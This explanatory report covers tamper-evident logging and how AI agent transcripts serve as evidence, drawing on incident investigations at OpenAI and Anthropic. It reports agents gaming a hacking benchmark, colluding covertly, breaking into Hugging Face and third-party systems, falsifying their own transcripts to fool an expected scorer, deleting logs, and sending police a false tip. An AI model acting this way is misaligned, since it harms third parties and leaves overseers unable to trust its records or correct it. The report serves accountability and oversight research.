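The timestamping service might collude with the firm, and Haber and Stornetta proposed two remedies. In the first, each timestamp includes data from the previous request, so a false timestamp would have to fit between genuine ones that other customers already hold. A doubter can ask those customers for their timestamps. The second remedy needs no central service. The document's hash determines which k users have to sign it, so a forger cannot choose the signers. If a fraction ε of the users would help a forger, the forger has to try (1/ε)^k hashes on average before finding one that selects only helpers. With one dishonest user in ten and ten signatures, this comes to ten billion tries.

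Publishing the hash makes a split view harder, since everyone sees the same hash. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing it in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places would keep the newspapers on microfilm. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. A 2018 photograph shows Haber with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*.

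The owner can rewrite any entries logged since the last published hash until the next one is published. If the firm published a hash every midnight, it would have nearly ten hours after the 14:05 deletion to alter its log. Publishing more often costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of publishing on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that no single party can feasibly rewrite. Their figures are for 100,000 events at one event a second, on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on the Ethereum blockchain.

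| Events between published roots | Time open to rewriting | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |

Publishing every 100 events directly on Ethereum would cost $6,885. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices, which vary a lot. They also warn that an operator might delay publication on purpose, and that someone would have to watch the schedule to notice.

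When roots were published, the system exposed all ten forks. But a published root is only 32 bytes. If the firm loses the log, or claims to have lost it, the root proves that a log existed but not what it contained.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested system of public logs, Certificate Transparency, was built for web security rather than AI. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 intruders broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued fraudulent certificates. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, and the IETF published its specification in 2013.

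Certificate authorities submit their certificates to publicly searchable logs built on Merkle trees. The log's operator replies with a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, currently up to 24 hours. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject public certificates that lack these promises, and usually require them from at least two logs. Website owners can run a monitor, which is software that watches the logs for certificates in their name.

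In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Google did not need access to Symantec's own records to discover this. The number of certificates Symantec had issued without the website owners' knowledge eventually reached 187, and Google made the company log all its new certificates from June 2016.

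The logs are of little use if nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring had missed them. Crosby and Wallach had already pointed out that tampering with any log will go undetected if nobody examines it.

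Logs have also broken by accident. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, left a certificate log run by DigiCert with a signed root that did not match its entries. DigiCert could not repair the log and closed it to new certificates. An investigator who finds a broken chain in an AI system's log should consider crashes and disk errors before concluding that somebody forged it.

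Certificate Transparency gives even a dishonest certificate authority a reason to log the certificates it issues, because the main browsers reject unlogged certificates, making them nearly useless. Logs of agents' actions generally lack this advantage, because an agent's action has the same effect whether or not anyone records it. In the 14:05 case, the cloud host carried out the delete command without checking whether it appeared in any log.

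### Witnesses

Public logs can still have split views, where the operator shows different versions of the log to different parties. The operator of a certificate log could show one tree to a browser and another to a monitor, and the two would have to compare roots to find out. Certificate Transparency's designers expected browsers and monitors to do this, but no general system for comparing roots came into wide use. Witnesses make the comparison in a more organized way.

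A witness is an outside party that signs a log's roots. It keeps the last root it signed. When the firm that owns the log presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is correct. An investigator accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose the firm has five witnesses and the investigator requires four signatures. To get two conflicting versions accepted, the firm needs eight signatures, so at least three of the five witnesses must sign both. An honest witness won't sign both, because no consistency proof connects the two versions.

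Witnesses see only hashes, so a firm can use a competitor or a customer as a witness without revealing its tickets. For the same reason, witnesses can't vouch for what the entries contain. The investigator also has to ask who chose the witnesses, because signatures from five of the firm's subsidiaries would be no better evidence than the firm's own signature.

The random signers that Haber and Stornetta proposed were an early form of witness. Bayer and colleagues compared them to a newspaper advertisement that also leaves a record of who saw it, so nobody has to rely on the witnesses keeping files. Schneier and Kelsey described how two logging machines can act as witnesses for each other by exchanging their current chain hashes, with each recording the other's in its own log. If the firm and the cloud host had done this at 14:03, the firm could not have changed an entry made before then without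 its chain conflicting with the hash in the host's log.

### SCITT and the proposals for agents

SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is an IETF project that applies public logs to other kinds of statements. An issuer signs a statement about a product, for example that a software release passed a test. A transparency service checks that the statement meets the service's rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which contains a signed inclusion proof. Anyone who has the statement and the receipt can check both without contacting the service. The receipt shows that the issuer made the statement and that the service logged it.

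Several people have proposed using SCITT for AI agents. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a draft submitted to the IETF, would translate agents' differing transcript formats into a common one that SCITT services can log. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (May 2026) asked the IETF to consider a working group on auditing agents across organizations. The group would define common records of who started an action and under what authority, and adapt SCITT to them. A related draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), was still an individual document in September.

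Another draft, *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), keeps the signing key out of the agent's reach. The platform that operates the log signs every statement, so an agent cannot forge its own audit trail. This is useful when investigators suspect the agent, but if the platform belongs to the accused operator, the operator is still signing evidence about itself.

### Log designs for AI agents

The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which automatic rules checked the proposal, whether a human approved it, what command the software ran and what changed as a result. It also records the material the agent had retrieved, the software versions and any other agent that requested the action. Recording the proposed and executed commands separately would help in the 14:05 case, where the model's developer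 can see only what the model wrote. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because developers may forbid customers to log it.

The complete system used 512 bytes per event and took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20.3 microseconds for plain logging. Closing a batch of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds because the system also had to prepare a blockchain transaction. These delays are negligible compared with most tool calls. The measurements come from simulated agents on one computer, except for 38 events from five real coding runs, which showed a similar pattern.

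Bindschaedler and colleagues also compared two ways of searching for the rule check on a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the recorder's labeled fields returned only the correct one. The researchers had planted the failures and written the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident should expect a smaller gain.

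*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers more of a system's history. Its open-source library records training runs, tests, deployments and changes of settings in one hash-chained file, along with human approvals and the reasons for them. After the 14:05 deletion, such a file could help to establish identity by showing which version of the model the firm was running, what instructions it had and who had approved it for use. For individual requests, the library records the response time and hashes of the request and reply, so an investigator needs to get the full text from somewhere else. Ojewale and colleagues report no measurements of speed or storage, and they caution that a verified sequence of events does not show that one event caused another.

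The paper says that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. But replaying the chain can't reveal truncation unless the auditor has a later hash from another source. The paper mentions outside timestamps as an option, but the library keeps its chain in a single file, the same arrangement that failed to detect the deleted last event in the Flight Recorder tests.

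*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs. Each record contains the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures and RFC 3161 timestamps are optional. The August revision also requires a field showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the agent needs a record before and another after. The draft treats logs that an agent writes about itself as weaker evidence. For more demanding uses, it recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through.

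To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and requires hashes instead. In the 14:05 case, the investigator could get the delete command that the cloud host received, hash it, and look for that hash in the firm's log. A match would be strong evidence that the agent's software had requested the deletion. Failing to find a match would mean little, because the host may have stored the command in a slightly different form, and any difference changes the hash.

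Privacy law may also require an operator to delete a record. Under the draft, the operator replaces the record with a marker that gives the time of the deletion, the reason, the type of action and the old record's hash. The next record's link still matches this hash, so checking software accepts the gap. An investigator can tell that the operator removed a tool call, but not what the call did. Because a log can pass verification even when its most important entry is gone, an investigator should count the markers as well as check the verification result.

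| Design | What binds the owner | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Roots on a public blockchain | 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event; $2.30 in projected fees per 100,000 events |
| Audit trail library (Ojewale and colleagues) | Nothing in the prototype | Not measured |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Optional outside timestamps | About 2 milliseconds per signed record; 50 to 200 milliseconds per timestamp |

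Sharif attributes the last row's figures to "commodity hardware" without describing the tests. Sharif also calls the draft a standard in its title, but it is not one. Anybody can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF lists this one as an individual document that no part of the organization has adopted. The current version expires in February 2027 unless it is renewed or replaced. An operator that says its logs "follow the IETF standard" for agents is claiming an endorsement the IETF has not given.

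### Missing and false entries

All these methods establish a log's integrity, but none of them shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it or that the log is complete. Better cryptography will not help, because a hash covers only its input.

Tamper-evidence checks cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the firm invents a harmless session at 14:03 and promptly has it timestamped and witnessed, the false entry is as well protected as a genuine one. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source can insert garbage into their log. They promise only that nobody can secretly hide or change an event once it is there. Schneier and Kelsey write that after an intruder takes over a logging machine, it will write "whatever the attacker wants it to write". An owner who controlled the machine all along could also make it write false entries.

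Crosby and Wallach partly address the problem of missing entries with a way to label events so that a log's owner can prove that a search returned every matching entry. The firm could use it to prove that its log has no entry labeled as a deletion between 14:00 and 14:10, without handing over the rest of the log. This would show that the log records no deletion, but not whether the agent deleted the database, which is what the customer wants to know. The proof also depends on correct labels.

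Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that the Flight Recorder does not aim for completeness. Each batch contains a hash of the one before, so the system reveals a missing batch but not an event that never reached the recorder. They suggest that special hardware could one day make the recorder harder to bypass by proving that an unmodified gateway was running, but they have not built this.

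The firm's four entries might therefore have correct hashes, a timestamp from 14:03 and signatures from five independent witnesses. Every check would still pass if the agent sent the delete command at 14:05 over a connection the recorder did not cover.

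## When the AI system can alter its own records

Discussions of log tampering usually assume the tamperer is an employee, an intruder or the log's owner. An AI agent that can run commands could also tamper with its own transcript, because part of that transcript comes from the machine it is working on. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and during the same days some of them falsified parts of their own transcripts. The fullest public test of agents' records as evidence followed that attack.

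### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent gets a piece of software with a particular flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container, an isolated software environment. OpenAI intended to keep the agents from communicating, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

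ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They held back from submitting the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to search their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to make their transcripts look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

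According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories during the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that when agents wrote in their reasoning about falsifying transcripts, they always had the scorer in mind rather than a human investigator. That makes little difference to the investigator, who has to work from the same transcripts.

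### Three visits to OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
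- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

The investigators relied on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, but had neither in usable form when they started. The board's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the models' full reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

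| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | Share of the activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in this set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for missed matches, this suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent in the tests that had used the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts.

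OpenAI's first search was a reasonable one for somebody who wanted to understand the attack, but it missed most of the activity. Nothing in this history suggests that OpenAI was hiding the other 70%. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified their own transcripts. If they had stopped after two visits, they would have missed their most important finding on concealment.

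### Tracing 100 messages

An investigator needs a second record to test whether the first is complete. Here the message board was the second record, because a complete set of transcripts would include the action that posted each message. Wijk and colleagues randomly selected 100 messages from July 7 to 13, excluding fragments of files, and had an AI model search every transcript for the source of each one.

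Of the 100 sampled messages, the model traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. For six more, it found the agent, or an agent whose script had sent the message, but not the action. It could not find who wrote the last one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. Because the sample is fairly small, sampling error means the true share of exact matches could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

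Most of the transcripts had small gaps. Some broke off early, and others were missing parts because of container resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. By a separate calculation, resets erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some agents hoped to use resets to clear incriminating parts of their transcripts, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by July 13.

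The test could reveal gaps only in the records of what agents did on this one board. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication within the package store, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged files on outside services, including Hugging Face itself. Because OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for users of the board, agents that joined the attack without using it could be missing from both records. The earlier search for signs of intrusion might have caught some of them.

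The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated them from timestamps that appeared in what an agent read, such as a website's reply. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times, one at a time, and predicted each from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. That is accurate enough to follow an attack that lasted days, but a five-minute error could decide the dispute in the 14:05 case, where the firm says its agent closed the ticket three minutes before the deletion.

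Any agent could also post to the board under any name. On July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. The agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 of them had published keys by the end of that day. The signatures showed that the same key holder had sent a series of messages, but not which agent held the key. The investigators were not confident that names usually matched agents until they had enough transcripts to trace the messages themselves.

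### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript shows a command that the machine did not run as written or a result that the command did not produce. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned a different word that the agent had set up in advance.

The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because the automated search that produced the figure missed several cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that started the message board. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering, and looser definitions gave estimates of around 50%. The ability also spread quickly. Agents that worked out how to falsify a result shared their tools on the board, and at least 30 agents had done it by the end of July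 9. An investigator who knows that one agent in a group has falsified its transcript therefore can't assume that the others were unable to do the same.

Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but they could not rule out larger ones that nobody noticed, since a good falsification is made to be hard to see. They think it unlikely that agents went from crude tests to complete concealment without leaving any cases in between. This argument is sensible for agents that were learning as they went, but it would be much weaker for a model that already knew how to conceal falsifications when the incident began.

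Two features of this incident made the falsifications easier to find. The agents had to prepare them, and the transcripts show the preparations. The agents also wrote openly about tampering in their reasoning, although a scorer with the whole transcript could have read that too. The investigators aren't sure why. One possibility they raise is that the models may never have learned to expect a scorer to read their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training them on it.

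The firm in the 14:05 case would lack most of this second kind of evidence, because it would probably have only a summary of the model's reasoning. It would have to ask the model's developer for the rest.

### Records outside the agents' reach

Agents frequently edited or deleted the log files they could find in their own containers. This did not change the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. Many agents wrote that the files they could reach were probably not the ones that mattered, but some deleted them anyway in case it helped.

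Keeping the transcript elsewhere protected entries that OpenAI's system had already recorded, but it did not stop an agent from sending that system a false result, which the system then stored unchanged. A hash chain would also have preserved the false result. This explains why the investigators found 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls but none in which an agent had rewritten an earlier entry.

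The records were protected only while the agents stayed out of the systems that held them. By July 19, according to a talk by OpenAI that Wijk and colleagues cite, agents had administrator rights on the group of machines that ran the package store. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, so agents could have deleted or changed messages before then. The investigators think this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and every earlier attempt the investigators saw had failed. But they could not check, because they had no transcripts from the days after July 13.

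The transcripts are also in doubt, because the agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure between July 13 and 19, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that some of them became able to edit past entries then. A copy made on July 13 by someone outside OpenAI would have removed most of this doubt.

Hugging Face's account of when it shut the agents out corroborates the transcripts. However, OpenAI reports that the agents had the equivalent of administrator access to one of Hugging Face's clusters, so they may have been able to alter some of the victim's logs too.

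### An analyst from among the attackers

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Copies of it searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

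Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis left out a large amount of data, which the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

More worryingly, the model's analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's first analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, that review suggested the first may have been exaggerated, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

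Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that the model lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Axios quotes Cotra making a similar point.

This weakness affects some of the investigators' conclusions more than others. They could check a finding that an agent had falsified a result by reading the transcript, but they mostly had to accept the model's report that a search for hidden tampering had found nothing. A claim that a system was not involved in an incident consists almost entirely of such negative findings. Using another developer's model would have removed the conflict of interest, though that model might well have made the ordinary mistakes too.

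### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. It explained that an agent first gained administrator access to the package store on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. This period excluded the first message boards, which agents had set up in May, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data, though OpenAI gave them much of what they requested and let them interview nine researchers in some depth.

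The team also could not question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it meant the team could not test how the model behaved in a similar situation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could say at the start of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. The three investigators, who are named, wrote that no redaction had affected their conclusions except where the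 text notes it.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

METR had wanted a broader inquiry. Shortly before the work began, it proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement with OpenAI dropped three of the questions METR had proposed: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The question about a wider pattern would have been useful because OpenAI had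 not yet acknowledged its agents' activity on the German wiki.

Critics objected to the small team, the narrow questions and OpenAI's power to redact. Some argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation can edit the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. In the institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

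OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the outside investigators published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. Without such passages, a reader has to accept OpenAI's description of why the agents acted as they did. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

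In defending the arrangement, the investigators stress that OpenAI widened their access twice. In early August they offered to proceed with the data they already had, as long as they could state its limits. OpenAI at first chose this option because collecting more data would take time, but changed course after its own check showed how little the 285 transcripts covered. This is good evidence that OpenAI was cooperating in good faith, and it made the final report far better. But the investigators had no right to the extra transcripts, and an operator with something to hide could have withheld them.

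### If OpenAI had denied involvement

OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the attack before the investigators arrived, so the investigators never had to prove that its agents were responsible. The records would have been more than enough to do so, because a few transcripts matching the intrusion at Hugging Face establish involvement even if others are missing or partly false.

The same records would have had to be much more complete to support a denial. Suppose they contain a share c of the agents' actions and the gaps are random. The chance that the records miss all of n harmful actions is then (1 − c)^n.

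| Share of activity in the records | Chance of missing one harmful action | Chance of missing all of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | About 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

By this measure, even the first 285 transcripts would almost certainly have exposed an attack by 700 agents, if OpenAI had chosen them without bias. The final set could still easily miss a single command like the one at 14:05. The real odds of detection are worse than those in the table because gaps are not random. Resets came in waves, a transcript that ends early omits many consecutive actions, and a deceptive agent or operator would try to put the gap where the harmful action was.

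The test with 100 messages would also have been harder to interpret if OpenAI had denied involvement. Everyone agreed that OpenAI's agents had written the messages, so an untraceable message pointed to a gap in the transcripts. In a dispute, the obvious records to sample would have been the malicious requests in Hugging Face's logs. A request with no match in OpenAI's transcripts could mean either that the transcripts were incomplete or that somebody else had sent it.

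Hugging Face's logs alone might not have led to OpenAI. The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials and sent part of their traffic through a server that another company had rented from the cloud provider Modal. An investigator who started from those accounts and addresses would have found the users and that company first.

OpenAI could have issued a sincere but false denial during the four days it took to connect its agents to the intrusion. According to OpenAI, one earlier sign of trouble came on June 27, when a monitoring alert led its staff to agents using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of failure among the report's main revelations.

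OpenAI did make some narrower claims of non-involvement. In May, agents in a different training run found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI writes that it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion. That may be correct, but OpenAI also writes in the same report that the research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents were using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. The May activity could have influenced the July attack through training even if the agents shared no credentials or messages.

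OpenAI also assured the investigators that no critical steps toward the attack had taken place between June 26 and July 6. When it replaced the package store on July 6, the new one started without the old messages. OpenAI says it had preserved the old store's data the day before, but Wijk and colleagues saw no messages from those ten days and only one transcript, so they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

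## Searching records for an act that may not be there

OpenAI's statement that it has no evidence linking the May activity to the July attack is a common kind of denial, in which the operator has searched its records and found nothing. The value of this result depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that the search would have found the act if the agent had committed it. The rate is low if the search left out the relevant record, or if the person or program reading it would not have recognized the act.

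Operators rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge a search of their records. Anthropic has published more than most, partly because its first search missed an incident.

### Anthropic's scans

Anthropic began reviewing its tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by July 24. In six of the runs, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organization. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, and their instructions said they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left internet access on in test environments from an outside partner, Irregular.

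The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. On July 22 Anthropic could have sincerely said that it knew of no such case and that nobody had complained, but it had hardly looked. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

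For the July scan, Anthropic had AI agents search the transcripts, a method it calls agentic search, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, the company found a set that the search had missed. These runs also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its intended target unreachable by giving it a conflicting network address. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the setup prevented this. It then got into a third party's system, gained administrator-level access and read one person's personal information. It had reached the internet by the same route as a model in one of the incidents Anthropic already knew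 about.

The first scan therefore failed because of its scope. It covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents happened because Anthropic was wrong about which environments were connected. A search that selects records based on the operator's beliefs will tend to miss cases where those beliefs were wrong.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that work for another agent). The scan had two stages:

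1. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts for incidents.

This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Its scope was much better than the first scan's because it checked each transcript for signs of a connection instead of relying on Anthropic to know which runs had one.

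Both stages could still miss real cases. The first pass would have filtered out an intrusion that left no sign of internet access in its transcript, and Claude did not review the other 472 million transcripts. The misses also compound, so if each stage catches 95% of the real cases that reach it, the whole scan catches about 90%.

The second stage used an AI model as its reader, and such a reader can accept what it reads too readily, as happened at OpenAI. Anthropic separately tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most serious, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to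 evade oversight, but a deceptive model could write such reassurances on purpose.

The widened scan did catch the Mythos 5 incident. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four cases are too few to establish a high detection rate. A scan that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. These four were probably also easier to find than average, because earlier searches had already found them.

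### What counts as a finding

A search can also find nothing because the operator has defined the target narrowly. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited several things, such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

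Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

This does not contradict Anthropic's September 9 statement that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the tip and several other cases as significantly less severe than the hacking incidents. But anyone who took the statement to mean that Claude had done nothing else wrong would have been mistaken. If the police had suspected an AI model earlier, they could have asked Anthropic to search for the exact text of the tip. That search would probably have had a much higher detection rate than a general search for serious misconduct.

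Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic evidently did not yet consider its detection rate for such cases good enough.

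Earlier, on August 31, Anthropic reported that automated monitors had searched recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to get out of its isolated environment. The monitors found none in evaluations that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools. But the four hacking incidents would not have counted as escapes, because they happened in a partner's environment where the connection was already open.

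In a post about attacks on its systems, METR (2026) makes a similar statement, that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR doesn't say how many transcripts it searched or how, but promises a more detailed update. Readers can't estimate a detection rate from this, so they have little to rely on beyond METR's reputation for care.

The same post contains a better-supported denial. Attackers had probed a part of METR's website where a bug exposed unpublished data, and METR concluded that they had not obtained any. To read the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to discover the bug, then find and download the right files without triggering any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely. This argument is stronger because a successful attack would probably have left error messages.

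### What an empty search does to the odds

Suppose an investigator in the 14:05 case initially thinks the firm's agent and someone else are equally likely to have deleted the database. The firm searches its transcripts for the delete command, using a method that would find it 90% of the time if it were there, and finds nothing.

Suppose the agent is responsible in 100 of 200 disputes like this one, and the search finds the command in 90 of those cases and misses it in 10. In the other 100, the agent is not responsible and there is nothing to find. (This assumes that someone checks every apparent match, so there are no false alarms.) The search finds nothing in 110 cases, and the agent is responsible in 10 of them. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability that the agent is responsible from 50% to 10/110, or about 9%.

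In general, if p is the probability of involvement before the search and d is the detection rate, the probability after an empty search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Probability before the search | After, if d = 50% | After, if d = 90% | After, if d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

The bottom row might apply if the cloud host's log showed that the delete request came from the firm's network address. If a search with a 90% detection rate then found nothing, the odds that the AI system sent the request would be nearly even.

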